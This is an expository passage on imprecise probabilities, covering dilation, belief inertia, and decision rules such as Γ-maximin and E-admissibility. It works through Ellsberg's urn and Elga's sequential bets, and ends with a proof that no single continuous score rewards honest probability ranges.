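| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Your credence in heads therefore widens from a sharp 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, whichever side shows. This widening is called *dilation*. An observation dilates a claim if every possible result would lower the claim's lower probability and raise its upper probability.

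### When dilation happens

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, restate its main theorems, which concern how the members of the set think the claim and the observation are related:

- If an observation dilates a claim, then for every possible result, the members that end up with the lowest probability for the claim took that result as evidence against it. Those that end up with the highest took it as evidence for it.
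- If the set also includes its end points and all averages of its members, then for every result some member regards it as irrelevant to the claim.
- Dilation is certain if, for every result, some member with the lowest *initial* probability takes it as evidence against the claim and some member with the highest initial probability takes it as evidence for the claim.

White's coin meets all these conditions. Every member of the set initially assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so each has both the lowest and the highest initial probability. If X shows, the probability of heads falls for members that assign X less than 0.5 and rises for those that assign it more. These changes are reversed if not-X shows. For the member that assigns X exactly 0.5, the result is irrelevant to heads. It also follows that an observation can't dilate a claim if the two are independent according to every member.

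Pedersen and Wheeler sought a necessary and sufficient condition for dilation. They measure departure from independence by dividing the probability that two claims are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio is 1 if the claims are independent, above 1 if each supports the other, and below 1 if each counts against the other. They propose that an observation dilates a claim exactly when, for every possible result, the members of the set near the bottom of the new range have a ratio below 1 and those near the top have a ratio above 1.

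Dilation always produces this pattern, but the pattern can occur without dilation. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance that the barometer will fall. The first puts rain at 0.4 if it falls and 0.6 if it doesn't, and the second puts rain at 0.5 and 0.1. Their overall probabilities of rain are 0.5 and 0.3. If the barometer falls, the range narrows from 0.3–0.5 to 0.4–0.5, even though the first forecaster, now at the bottom, took the fall as evidence against rain and the second, now at the top, took it as evidence for rain. If it doesn't fall, they swap places and the range widens to 0.1–0.6. Including every weighted average of the two opinions makes no difference. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, likewise give counterexamples to some of Pedersen and Wheeler's results, so the 1993 theorems are safer to rely on.

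### Is the painted side irrelevant to the toss?

One of White's two complaints about dilation is that it lets irrelevant evidence change your credences. You know almost nothing about X, so seeing X on the face-up side of a fair coin seems irrelevant to how the coin landed.

Widening is plainly reasonable in some cases. Walley describes two tosses of a fair coin in which the second may depend on the first in some unknown way, perhaps because someone arranges for it always to match or always to differ. The probability of two heads is then anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If you learn that the second toss landed heads, you divide that range by 1/2, the probability of heads on the second toss, and your credence that the first did too widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler regard this dilation as uncontroversial, and few people would insist on staying at 0.5 when the second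 toss may depend entirely on the first.

Defenders of credal sets say that White's coin is similar, since the painted side is evidence about how the coin landed for anyone with an opinion about X. Seeing X on top would be strong evidence of heads if you were nearly certain that X was true, or of tails if you were nearly certain that it was false. Seeing X is irrelevant to the toss only if your credence in X is exactly 0.5. Joyce therefore distinguishes evidence that you know to be independent of a claim from evidence that bears on it in an unknown way. If you treated the painted side as independent of the toss, you would be claiming knowledge about X that you don't have.

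Hart and Titelbaum, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attribute the oddity to the kind of thing you learn. When X shows, you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, and people have poor intuitions about conditioning on an "if and only if" even when their credences are sharp. The table above supports this explanation, since a sharp believer with a credence of 0.9 in X must raise her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9 when X shows, which many people would also find surprising. The explanation doesn't cover Walley's tosses, which involve no such statement, but it does cover the case of dilation that people find strangest.

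Pedersen and Wheeler try to accommodate both sides. They point out that in a credal set, one event can be irrelevant to the *range* of probabilities for another even if some members of the set treat the two as related, and that this irrelevance need not run both ways. In their model, seeing the painted side leaves your credence in heads at 0.5, while learning that the coin landed heads would dilate your credence about which side is showing. To show that this is a sensible way to act, they describe a game in which you win a euro for correctly guessing how the coin landed and lose a euro for a wrong guess. If you choose your guess by tossing another fair coin, your expected loss is zero whatever the truth about X, whereas an opponent who knew that you always guessed heads could ruin you.

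But a guess chosen by a fair coin is right half the time however the first coin landed, so the game shows that random guessing is safe without showing that 0.5 is the right credence in heads. And any probability function in the set that gives X a probability of 0.9 and makes the toss independent of X must give heads 0.9 when X shows. A model that keeps heads at 0.5 must leave that function out or update it by something other than ordinary conditioning. Pedersen and Wheeler say they are more interested in showing that such a model is consistent than in defending it as correct.

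The problem also arises without numbers. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern consider believers who make only comparisons, such as being at least as confident of one thing as of another. Suppose someone is equally confident of heads and tails but has no view about whether X is likelier than not-X. Once the coin lands with X showing, heads and X must be either both true or both false, so she has to compare X with not-X in the same way as heads with tails. She must therefore either lose her opinion about the coin or gain one about X. Anyone who distinguishes suspending judgement from being equally confident will face this difficulty in some form.

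### Should you widen your credence before the toss?

White's other complaint is that you would have to change your credence in heads before the coin is tossed. You already know that your range for heads will soon be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever you see. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle* requires your present credence to match the credence you know you will have later, at least if you know that you will reach it by responding rationally to new information. So you should adopt the range of 0.1 to 0.9 now. But the coin is fair, and painting it does not seem to be a reason to give up a credence of 0.5 before the toss.

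Topey explains in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that keeping your credence in heads at 0.5 throughout does not help. Once X shows, your credence in X has to equal your credence in heads. If your credence in heads stays at 0.5, your credence in X must move to 0.5, as it would have if not-X had shown. By Reflection, you should then have had a sharp credence of 0.5 in X from the beginning. So if you accept Reflection and respect the known chance of heads, you can't have an imprecise credence in X.

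Joyce replies that the state you end up in depends on what you see. The range for heads is the same either way, but the two states are "complementary". The members of the set that give heads a high probability are those that favoured X if X shows, and those that doubted X if not-X shows. So you have no single future state to adopt in advance.

Topey doubts that this kind of difference matters. Mark has a credence of 0.3 that Amanda came to his party, and 0.7 for each of Becky and Carl. A friend is going to tell him either that Amanda and Becky both came or both stayed away, or the same thing about Amanda and Carl. On Topey's figures, Mark will have a credence of 0.5 in Amanda's presence either way, so he should move to 0.5 now, even though one future state would link Amanda to Becky and the other to Carl. (If the three guests' attendance is independent, and the friend picks at random when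 both statements are true, the right figure is about 0.43, because her choice of statement is itself evidence. The argument does not need the exact number.)

Topey also gives a proof that starts from Joyce's claim that your credence in heads after X shows would differ from your credence in heads after not-X shows. One of these equals your credence in X, and the other equals your credence in not-X. The toss doesn't change your credence in X or in not-X, so the two must have differed all along, even though you had no more evidence for one than for the other.

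Joyce probably has to concede that your attitude to heads, taken by itself, would be the same in both cases. He can still deny that Reflection applies to ranges. For sharp credences, Reflection follows from the rules of probability when you are sure that you will condition on whatever you learn, since your present credence must then be the average of your possible future ones. Mark has to change his credence of 0.3 because it is not the average of two future credences of 0.5. In White's case, every member of the credal set already meets this requirement. For the member that assigns 0.9 to X, the updated probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The range therefore widens even though no member's probability for heads changes in a way that was predictable from that member's own probabilities.

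The complaint also depends on the range being symmetric around 0.5. If your range for X were 0.2 to 0.7, your range for heads would become 0.2 to 0.7 if X showed and 0.3 to 0.8 if not-X showed, so you could not adopt your future range in advance because you would not know which of the two it would be. But you could still foresee losing your sharp 0.5, and anyone who thinks that learning should never predictably make you lose an opinion will object to that too.

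In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by ruling out credal sets that would dilate. Both approaches have drawbacks in White's case. The philosopher Henry Kyburg changed the rule by always using the most precise estimate available, which keeps heads at 0.5 but conflicts with conditioning. Ruling out dilating sets requires a sharp 0.5 for X, but the credal set was meant to avoid choosing that number without evidence.

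### Can free information hurt?

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for someone who maximizes expected utility with a sharp probability function. She can ignore what she learns and act as she would have anyway, and she changes her choice only if she then expects to do better. Levi and Seidenfeld responded with an example of dilation, and Good's 1974 reply is the first published record of the phenomenon.

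A bet on White's coin shows why dilation threatens the theorem. A ticket costs 45p and pays £1 if the coin lands heads. If you must decide without seeing the coin, the ticket is worth 50p to you, for an expected profit of 5p. Now suppose you look first and judge options by their worst expected value over the credal set. Whichever side shows, the ticket's worst expected value is 10p, so you refuse it. You can foresee this, so you should be willing to pay up to 5p *not* to look.

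Yet an agent who used any single probability function from the set for the later decision would not pay to avoid looking. An agent whose probability for X is 0.9 expects to value the ticket at 90p half the time and buy it, and at 10p the other half and refuse it, for an average profit of 22.5p. An agent whose probability is 0.5 expects a profit of 5p after either result. Good's theorem still holds for each function, but it fails for the whole set because an agent following the cautious rule refuses the ticket after either result, a policy that is not optimal under any function in the set. How harmful dilation is therefore depends on the decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bradley and Steele with showing that part of Good's result still holds for credal sets.

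### Belief inertia

Dilation involves learning something and becoming less definite. With *belief inertia*, a believer learns a great deal and her range does not move. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. You have one of these coins and no idea which. By Bayes' rule,

new odds on the 80% kind = old odds × (probability of the evidence if it is the 80% kind ÷ probability of the evidence if it is the 20% kind)

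Each head multiplies the odds by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so eight heads and two tails multiply them by 4,096.

| Tosses seen | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 0.1 to 0.9 | Starting from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 4 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 heads | 64 | 0.88 to 0.998 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 4,096 | 0.998 to 0.99997 | 0 to 1 |

The last column never changes because a vacuous credal set contains every possible starting opinion. For any final probability r, dividing its odds by 4,096 gives the starting odds that lead to it, and some member has those odds. For example, a member that began at about 0.00003 is at 0.1 after the ten tosses. Every member except those at exactly 0 and 1 has moved towards the 80% kind, but together they still fill the whole interval. Leaving out 0 and 1 would not narrow the range, since the set would still contain members as close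 to them as you like.

Joyce accepts the result. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder quotes Joyce's view that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how evidence should change your mind. This position is consistent but demanding, since someone who starts with every possible opinion about an untested coin, and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, must still have a probability range of 0 to 1 for heads on the next toss.

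### Repairs and their costs

Walley thought vacuous priors too trivial to be useful and recommended nearly vacuous ones. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a vacuous credence is never a legitimate state of belief. Starting with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 works well for the factory's coins, as the table shows, but it requires someone with no evidence to exclude probabilities below 0.1, which is an arbitrary end point.

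For a coin that could have any bias, limiting the starting range of probabilities for heads doesn't guarantee that the range will narrow with evidence. Vallinder proves that if the set includes every opinion that starts within the limits and rules out no interval of biases, then every probability inside the starting range is still represented after any number of tosses. This happens because some opinions in the set change very slowly with evidence. For example, the opinion Beta(5100, 900) gives heads a starting probability of 0.85, which falls only to 0.80 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. More tosses would lower it further, but the set also contains opinions that change even more slowly.

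A repair therefore has to exclude opinions that change too slowly with evidence. One set that does this contains every Beta(a, b) opinion in which a and b are positive and add up to 2. Its range for the probability of heads on the next toss starts as everything between 0 and 1, and narrows to between 0.499 and 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. This is consistent with the derivation for the factory's coins, because that derivation applied to a set whose members all agreed on how strongly each toss favoured one kind of coin over the other, and the members of this set need not agree on that.

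The requirement that a and b add up to 2 needs a justification. If they added up to 20, ten heads in a row would give a range of 0.33 to 1 rather than 0.83 to 1. The sum determines how fast to learn from the first few tosses, which is the kind of commitment Joyce objected to in sharp credences.

Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as needing more work, is to drop members of the set that gave the evidence a much lower probability than other members did. Suppose one of the factory's coins lands heads six times in a row. A member that assigned probability 1 to the coin being the 80% kind gave six heads a probability of 0.26, while a member that assigned probability 1 to the 20% kind gave it 0.00006. If you drop every member that gave the evidence less than a tenth of the highest probability, and update the rest, the range of probabilities that the coin is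 the 80% kind narrows from between 0 and 1 to between 0.998 and 1.

The cut-off is arbitrary, and the answer can depend on how you divide up the evidence. If you apply the same test after each toss, looking only at that toss, you never drop a member, because every member gives the next head a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. To avoid this, you would have to keep a running record of how accurate each member's predictions have been. The proposal also doesn't prevent dilation. In White's case, every member gave X a probability of exactly 1/2 of showing, so the test would drop none of them.

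Vallinder thinks the problem affects far more than beliefs about coins. Before someone has any evidence, if her credal set must include every probability function her evidence allows, it will give almost every uncertain claim a vacuous range. Principles such as matching one's credence to a known chance don't narrow these ranges, since they only determine what she should believe if she learns the chance. Almost all her beliefs would then be inert. To avoid this, she has to let her starting set depend partly on personal judgement, as subjectivists with sharp credences already do. The evidence alone then no longer determines which set to have, which weakens the argument that thin evidence requires credal sets but doesn't refute credal sets themselves.

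### What the width of a range measures

A range can be wide even when there is plenty of evidence, as the two witnesses who contradict each other showed. New evidence can also widen a range or leave it unchanged. In White's case, your range for heads widens when you see how the coin landed, even though you have forgotten nothing. In the inert case, your range is as wide after you see a thousand tosses as it was before the first.

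Part of the difficulty is that the width of a range describes disagreement about one claim, and evidence can spread disagreement from one claim to another. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (2022) distinguishes the kind of uncertainty involved in dilation from the kind that matters to whether people's opinions merge as evidence accumulates. The second kind depends on how far apart two probability functions are across all claims, usually measured by their largest difference on any single claim. Before White's toss, the largest difference between any two members of the set is 0.8, on X. Afterwards it is still 0.8, but on heads as well as X. The members are no further apart overall, even though the range for heads has widened from a single point to most of the interval from 0 to 1.

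If a forecaster reports only a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for heads, her listener can't tell whether she knows little about the coin's bias or knows that the coin is fair and has just seen it land with X showing. More tosses would help only in the first case. In the second, she needs to find out whether X is true.

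## Choosing between options with a set of probabilities

A stallholder must choose between selling umbrellas from her pitch tomorrow, selling ice cream, and renting the pitch to a neighbour for £40. She will earn £100 from umbrellas if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, while ice cream will earn her £100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. A forecasting system gives the probability of rain as between 0.2 and 0.7, and she has adopted that range as her own credence.

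If her credence were a sharp 0.45, umbrellas would have an expected value of £45 and ice cream one of £55, so she would sell ice cream. With the range, the expected value is between £20 and £70 for umbrellas and between £30 and £80 for ice cream. Umbrellas have the higher expected value if the probability of rain is above 0.5, and ice cream does if it is below 0.5. Her credal set includes probabilities of both kinds, so the two options are *incomparable* for her, meaning that she doesn't prefer either and doesn't think they are equally good.

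As with the two coins, a small improvement shows that she isn't indifferent. If she were, a £1 discount on the umbrellas would make her prefer them. It doesn't, because ice cream still has the higher expected value for every probability of rain in her set below 0.495.

Some behaviourists deny that indecision differs from indifference, because the stallholder must put something on the stall in the morning and her choice shows what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two can lead to different behaviour, since an indifferent person will always take the discount and an undecided one may not. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparability leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia answers that people adopted credal sets partly to represent such indecision. That reply is fair, but it doesn't give the stallholder a way to choose.

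### Four decision rules

Chandler compares several rules for choosing with a credal set, which decision theorists often call Γ (gamma), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Under *Γ-maximin*, you find each option's lowest expected value across the set and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are £20 for umbrellas, £30 for ice cream and £40 for renting, so the stallholder rents.

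Levi's *E-admissibility* rule permits an option if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under at least one probability in the set. Umbrellas qualify because they are best if the probability of rain is 0.7, and ice cream qualifies because it is best at 0.2. Renting does not qualify because, whatever the probability of rain, one of the two stocks has an expected value of at least £50, which is more than renting brings in.

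*Maximality* compares options in pairs. It permits an option if, for each alternative, the option's expected payoff is at least as high under some probability in the set, which can be a different one for each alternative. This rule permits renting, which has an expected payoff of £40, compared with £20 for umbrellas if the probability of rain is 0.2 and £30 for ice cream if it is 0.7. The stallholder may choose any of the three.

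The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, umbrellas score £45, ice cream £55 and renting £40, so she sells ice cream. If she gives the lowest value a weight above 0.8, she rents. If she gives it a weight of 1, the rule is the same as Γ-maximin.

| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Range of expected values | Rules that permit it |
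|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | £100 | £0 | £20 to £70 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Ice cream | £0 | £100 | £30 to £80 | E-admissibility, maximality, Hurwicz with equal weights |
| Renting | £40 | £40 | £40 | Γ-maximin, maximality |

Maximality permits every option that Γ-maximin or E-admissibility permits, but those two rules can disagree completely, as they do here. Their disagreement depends partly on which options she has. If she can fill half the stall with umbrellas and half with ice cream, she will earn £50 whatever the weather, and Γ-maximin then selects that option instead of renting.

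Some rules are too permissive to be much use. *Interval dominance* permits an option unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative. It would let the stallholder buy umbrellas at full price when the discounted ones are on offer, although that leaves her £1 worse off whatever the weather. Chandler proves that Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality never permit this kind of mistake.

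### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which many people seem to choose as if they had no sharp credence. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you have two choices to make:

- Would you rather win £100 if the ball is red, or £100 if it is blue?
- Would you rather win £100 if it is blue or yellow, or £100 if it is red or yellow?

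People commonly choose red in the first case and "blue or yellow" in the second. Both times they pick the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "blue or yellow".

No single probability function fits these choices if people maximize expected value. Call the probabilities of the three colours r, b and y. If someone prefers betting on red to betting on blue, then r > b, but if they also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern either, because every bet pays either £100 or nothing and the contradiction arises whatever £100 is worth to the person.

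A credal set for the urn gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3. Under Γ-maximin, the bet on red is worth £33 and the bet on blue is worth nothing, because there may be no blue balls. "Blue or yellow" is worth £67 and "red or yellow" only £33, because there may be no yellow balls. The rule therefore recommends the common pattern. The Hurwicz rule does too if it gives the lowest value more than half the weight. E-admissibility permits both the pattern and its reverse, so it does not explain why people favour one over the other.

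Ellsberg's own rule, which Mahtani's handbook chapter works through, takes a weighted average of an option's expected value on the person's best estimate and its lowest expected value across the set. If her best estimate is that blue and yellow are equally common, the bets in each pair tie on that estimate, so any weight on the lowest expected value makes her prefer the bet with known chances.

The philosopher Katie Steele, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that if a person had a sharp credence she merely couldn't introspect, her choices should still fit some probability function. The urn choices fit none, so they can support credal sets only if the sets represent credences that really are unsettled.

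Defenders of sharp credences can call the common choices a mistake or explain them another way. Resilience does not explain them, because a bet on blue has the same expected value whether or not the probability behind it is stable. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009 that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers you a bet may have arranged the odds against you. Suppose you give a probability of 0.1 that someone has removed whichever uncertain colour you need, and otherwise think blue and yellow equally likely. Your probability of winning is then 0.30 with blue and 0.33 with red. It is 0.63 with "red or yellow" and 0.67 with "blue or yellow". These sharp credences produce the common pattern because the probability of each uncertain colour now depends on the bet you take.

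This plausibly explains why people choose as they do. It doesn't make their choices reasonable when they know that nobody has tampered with the urn, but Γ-maximin recommends the same choices even then. Some experiments have also found these choices to be less common than most writers assume.

### Elga's two bets

A believer with a sharp credence always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable. If one side has an expected value of £2, the other has an expected value of −£2, and if the expected value is zero, both are acceptable. A believer with an imprecise credence can turn down both sides. This seems a sensible way to suspend judgement, but Elga argues that it causes problems when bets are offered one after another.

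Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you have decided whether to take it, offers you bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about the weather between the two offers, and you care only about money. Elga uses a credence in rain of 0.1 to 0.8, but the stallholder's range also works.

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.7 |
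|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | −£10 | £15 | £10 | −£2.50 |
| Bet B alone | £15 | −£10 | −£5 | £7.50 |
| Both | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Each bet on its own could have a negative expected value, so E-admissibility lets you refuse it. But if you refuse both, you miss the certain £5 you would get by taking both. Someone with a sharp probability never refuses both, because bet A is worth taking if her probability of rain is below 0.6, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

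Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets. He argues that no good decision rule for imprecise credences guarantees this. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility allow her to refuse both. A strict rule, such as treating a range of 0.1 to 0.8 as if it were its midpoint, makes her accept at least one, but it also requires her to put a value of exactly £45 on a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Elga says that evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to justify that price.

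Elga also considers rules that link the two choices. Under one rule, refusing bet A should narrow your credence to probabilities above 0.6, so that you then accept bet B. By the same reasoning, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain after putting on the poncho, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Under other rules, once you have refused bet A, you should form a plan to accept bet B and stick to it, or you should judge the sequence of choices as a whole. Elga objects that someone who has refused bet A faces the same gains and losses on bet B as someone who was never offered bet A. If she cares only about money, rationality cannot require her to accept bet B after refusing bet A but let her refuse it otherwise. He concludes that rational credences are always sharp.

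### Looking ahead to the second bet

Elga's survey of rules does not cover a stallholder who follows Γ-maximin and thinks ahead. If she has accepted bet A, accepting bet B guarantees her £5, while refusing it leaves her with a lowest expected value of −£2.50, so she will accept. If she has refused bet A, bet B has a lowest expected value of −£5, while refusing it leaves her with nothing, so she will refuse. She can work this out beforehand, so her choice about bet A is between a certain £5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets.

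Chandler proves that Γ-maximin never leads someone to refuse both bets, whatever her range. If her lowest probability of rain is above 0.4, bet B has a positive expected value on every probability in her set, so she will accept it if she has refused bet A. If her lowest probability is 0.4 or lower, the lowest expected value of refusing bet A is at most zero. The lowest expected value of accepting it is at least £5, because she can go on to accept bet B, so she will accept bet A. Chandler assumes that she knows her credal set, remembers what she chose, and is sure that her credence in rain will not change and that she will choose rationally later.

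Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin against Elga too, and Elga conceded in 2012, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that his argument does not work against the rule. The rule also passes his test about bet B, since the stallholder would refuse B both on its own and after refusing bet A. Unlike the midpoint rule, it does not bring back a single exact price for a ticket worth £100 if it rains. She would pay at most £20 to buy one and would want at least £70 to sell one.

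The concession seems to defeat Elga's claim that no acceptable rule exists, unless Γ-maximin is unacceptable for some other reason. Elga's errata mention one possible reason, which is that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with the bet on White's painted coin.

### Is it irrational to refuse both?

Chandler also shows that E-admissibility and maximality can permit refusing both bets even when the person thinks ahead, so anyone who prefers those rules has to challenge Elga's premise. Elga admits that he has no further argument for it and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Chandler points out that the premise doesn't follow from the principle that you should never choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens, because you never choose between taking both bets and taking neither. You decide on bet A and later on bet B, and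 each time, refusing does at least as well as accepting in some outcomes.

Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and they object that Elga's argument would equally show that no two goods are ever incomparable in value. Someone who cannot rank a violin against a painting might reasonably swap the violin for the painting and later swap the painting for a slightly worse violin. She ends up worse off, but few people would conclude that she must have had an exact exchange rate between violins and paintings.

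The philosopher Sarah Moss compares the bets to moral dilemmas. She holds that someone can rationally refuse bet A while identifying with a member of her credal committee who thinks rain likely, then change her mind and refuse bet B while identifying with one who thinks it unlikely. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, agrees that this can be rational when time has passed and the person has made some effort to reconsider. But Elga's bets come in quick succession, and in Mahtani's version the question is hardly worth agonizing over, so refusing both looks like a blunder rather than a change of mind.

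Mahtani nonetheless rejects the reply from Γ-maximin, because people with imprecise credences typically bet erratically. Offered a ticket for 45p that pays £1 if it rains, the stallholder might buy it on a whim, but she might just as easily have turned it down with the same evidence and the same wishes. If she can't predict what she will do about bet B, she can't think ahead in the way the reply requires. On Mahtani's view, a satisfactory rule has to allow for this instability and still explain why nobody sensible refuses both bets. That leaves the proposals about plans and sequences, which face Elga's objections. Sharp credences also face a problem, because if they require stable betting, then nearly all of us are irrational for wavering over such tickets.

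Mahtani's objection is strong as an account of how people behave, but weaker against Γ-maximin as a rule to adopt. She grants that a person might arbitrarily adopt a fixed policy for cases the evidence doesn't settle, and that person's bets would then be predictable. A software agent could have such a policy built in. A language model whose probabilities shift with the wording of the prompt is more like Mahtani's erratic bettor, and it could not safely rely on a prediction of its own next choice.

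### Who supplies the rule?

The stallholder's forecasting system gave her a range of 0.2 to 0.7 and left the decision to her. If the system ordered the stock itself, its developers would have to give it a decision rule. With the same range, it would rent out the pitch under Γ-maximin but buy ice cream under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights. E-admissibility would permit two different orders, so the developers would also have to give the system a way to choose between them.

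When a system reports probabilities but doesn't act on them, its reader has to choose the decision rule. She may want a cautious rule when she can't afford to lose money and a bolder one when she can, and she can choose between them without telling the system. If the system gives her only the midpoint, 45%, she can no longer make that choice, because she can't recover the worst case from a single number. The system still needs a rule of its own if someone scores its forecasts, because choosing what to report is then a decision too.

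## Why no single score can reward an honest range

Suppose the stallholder's forecasting system has an imprecise credence in rain of 0.2 to 0.7, and its developers want it to report exactly that range. The Brier score rewards honest reports of sharp credences, and the developers want a score that does the same for ranges. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no such score exists, at least if it has to be a single number that varies continuously with the report. They presented the theorem at a conference in 2011 and published it in a 2012 article.

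### Charging for width

If we extended the Brier score in an obvious way, by grading each range on whichever end turns out better, every forecaster would report the vacuous range from 0 to 1. Under this rule, a report of 0.2 to 0.7 for rain has a penalty, or loss, of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.2² = 0.04 if it stays dry. The range from 0 to 1 has a loss of 0 in both cases.

Asking for prices instead of probabilities doesn't reward an honest range either. The stallholder's honest prices for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains are £20 to buy and £70 to sell. If she instead offers to buy at £10 and sell at £80, she makes more from any trade that still takes place. Seidenfeld and colleagues remark that theorists of imprecise probability usually ignore this incentive to widen the range.

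So a score has to penalize a range for its width. If a range is graded by whichever end is closer to the outcome, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 has a loss of 1/16 whether or not the event happens, while a sharp 0.5 has a loss of 1/4. Without a width penalty, the range does better by 3/16.

If the charge is less than 3/16, everyone with a credence of exactly 0.5 does better by reporting the range, including someone who has tossed the coin ten thousand times. If it is more, reporting 0.5 has the smaller loss in both outcomes, so nobody has a reason to report the range, however little they know. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a charge equal to the width, which brings the range's loss to 9/16. At exactly 3/16, the two reports have the same loss in both outcomes, so the score gives nobody a reason to choose between them.

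The charge need not be proportional to width, but no other schedule does better. For each range centred on 0.5, there is one charge at which it ties with a sharp 0.5:

| Range | Loss before any charge | Charge that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

If developers set the penalty for each range so that it scores the same as a sharp probability, forecasters have no reason to prefer one over the other. Any smaller penalty rewards well-informed forecasters for reporting a range as if they were ignorant, and any larger one rewards ignorant forecasters for reporting a sharp probability as if they were well informed.

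### The assumptions

Perhaps a cleverer formula would work. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, prove a slightly more general version of the theorem, and they name six assumptions that cannot all hold together. They state them as conditions on beliefs and the accuracy of beliefs. Put in terms of reports and scores, they are:

- **Admissibility.** If one report does at least as well as another whatever happens, then anyone who could reasonably give the second could reasonably give the first.
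- **Imprecision.** Forecasters may have, and report, sets of numbers as well as single numbers.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in a range makes only a tiny change in its score.
- **Quantifiability.** The score is one number.
- **Extensionality.** The score depends only on the report and on whether the event happened. The forecaster's evidence makes no difference to it.
- **Strict immodesty.** A forecaster's own belief is the only one she can reasonably report. This is strict propriety, extended to ranges.

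The theorem holds whether a forecaster uses Γ-maximin, E-admissibility or any other decision rule that respects admissibility. Seidenfeld and colleagues had assumed that a forecaster with a sharp credence maximizes expected utility, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the theorem holds without this assumption.

### A proof for the Brier score

Take a single event, and suppose the developers keep the Brier score for sharp reports. Any report, whether sharp or a range, has some loss *a* if the event happens and some loss *b* if it doesn't. For a sharp report of r, these are (1 − r)² and r², so

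√a + √b = (1 − r) + r = 1

Conversely, any two losses whose square roots add up to 1 are the losses of a sharp report, namely √b.

Whatever formula the developers choose for scoring ranges, it assigns two losses, a and b, to any given range.

- **The sum is less than 1.** Then there is a number r between √b and 1 − √a. Because r is greater than √b, a sharp report of r has a loss of more than b if the event doesn't happen. Because 1 − r is greater than √a, it has a loss of more than a if the event does happen. So a forecaster with a sharp credence of r does better by reporting the range.
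- **The sum is more than 1.** Then there is a number r between 1 − √a and √b, and the same comparisons come out the other way. A sharp report of r has a smaller loss than the range in both outcomes, so nobody should report the range, even if it is exactly what they believe. (If the range has no loss at all in one outcome, a report of 0 or 1 ties with it there and beats it in the other.)
- **The sum is exactly 1.** The range ties in both outcomes with the sharp report √b, so a forecaster who believes the range has no reason to report it rather than that number.

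Honesty is not the only best policy in any of these cases, so the score is not strictly proper. The range from 0.25 to 0.75 shows how some natural formulas fail:

| How the score treats the range 0.25 to 0.75 | Loss in either outcome | √a + √b | Compared with a sharp 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its better end | 0.0625 | 0.5 | The range wins in both outcomes |
| By its midpoint | 0.25 | 1 | They tie in both outcomes |
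| By the average loss of the numbers in it | 0.271 | 1.04 | The sharp report wins in both outcomes |
| By its worse end | 0.5625 | 1.5 | The sharp report wins in both outcomes |

Grading a range by its better end always gives a sum of 1 minus the width, and grading it by its worse end always gives 1 plus the width, so both formulas fail for every range.

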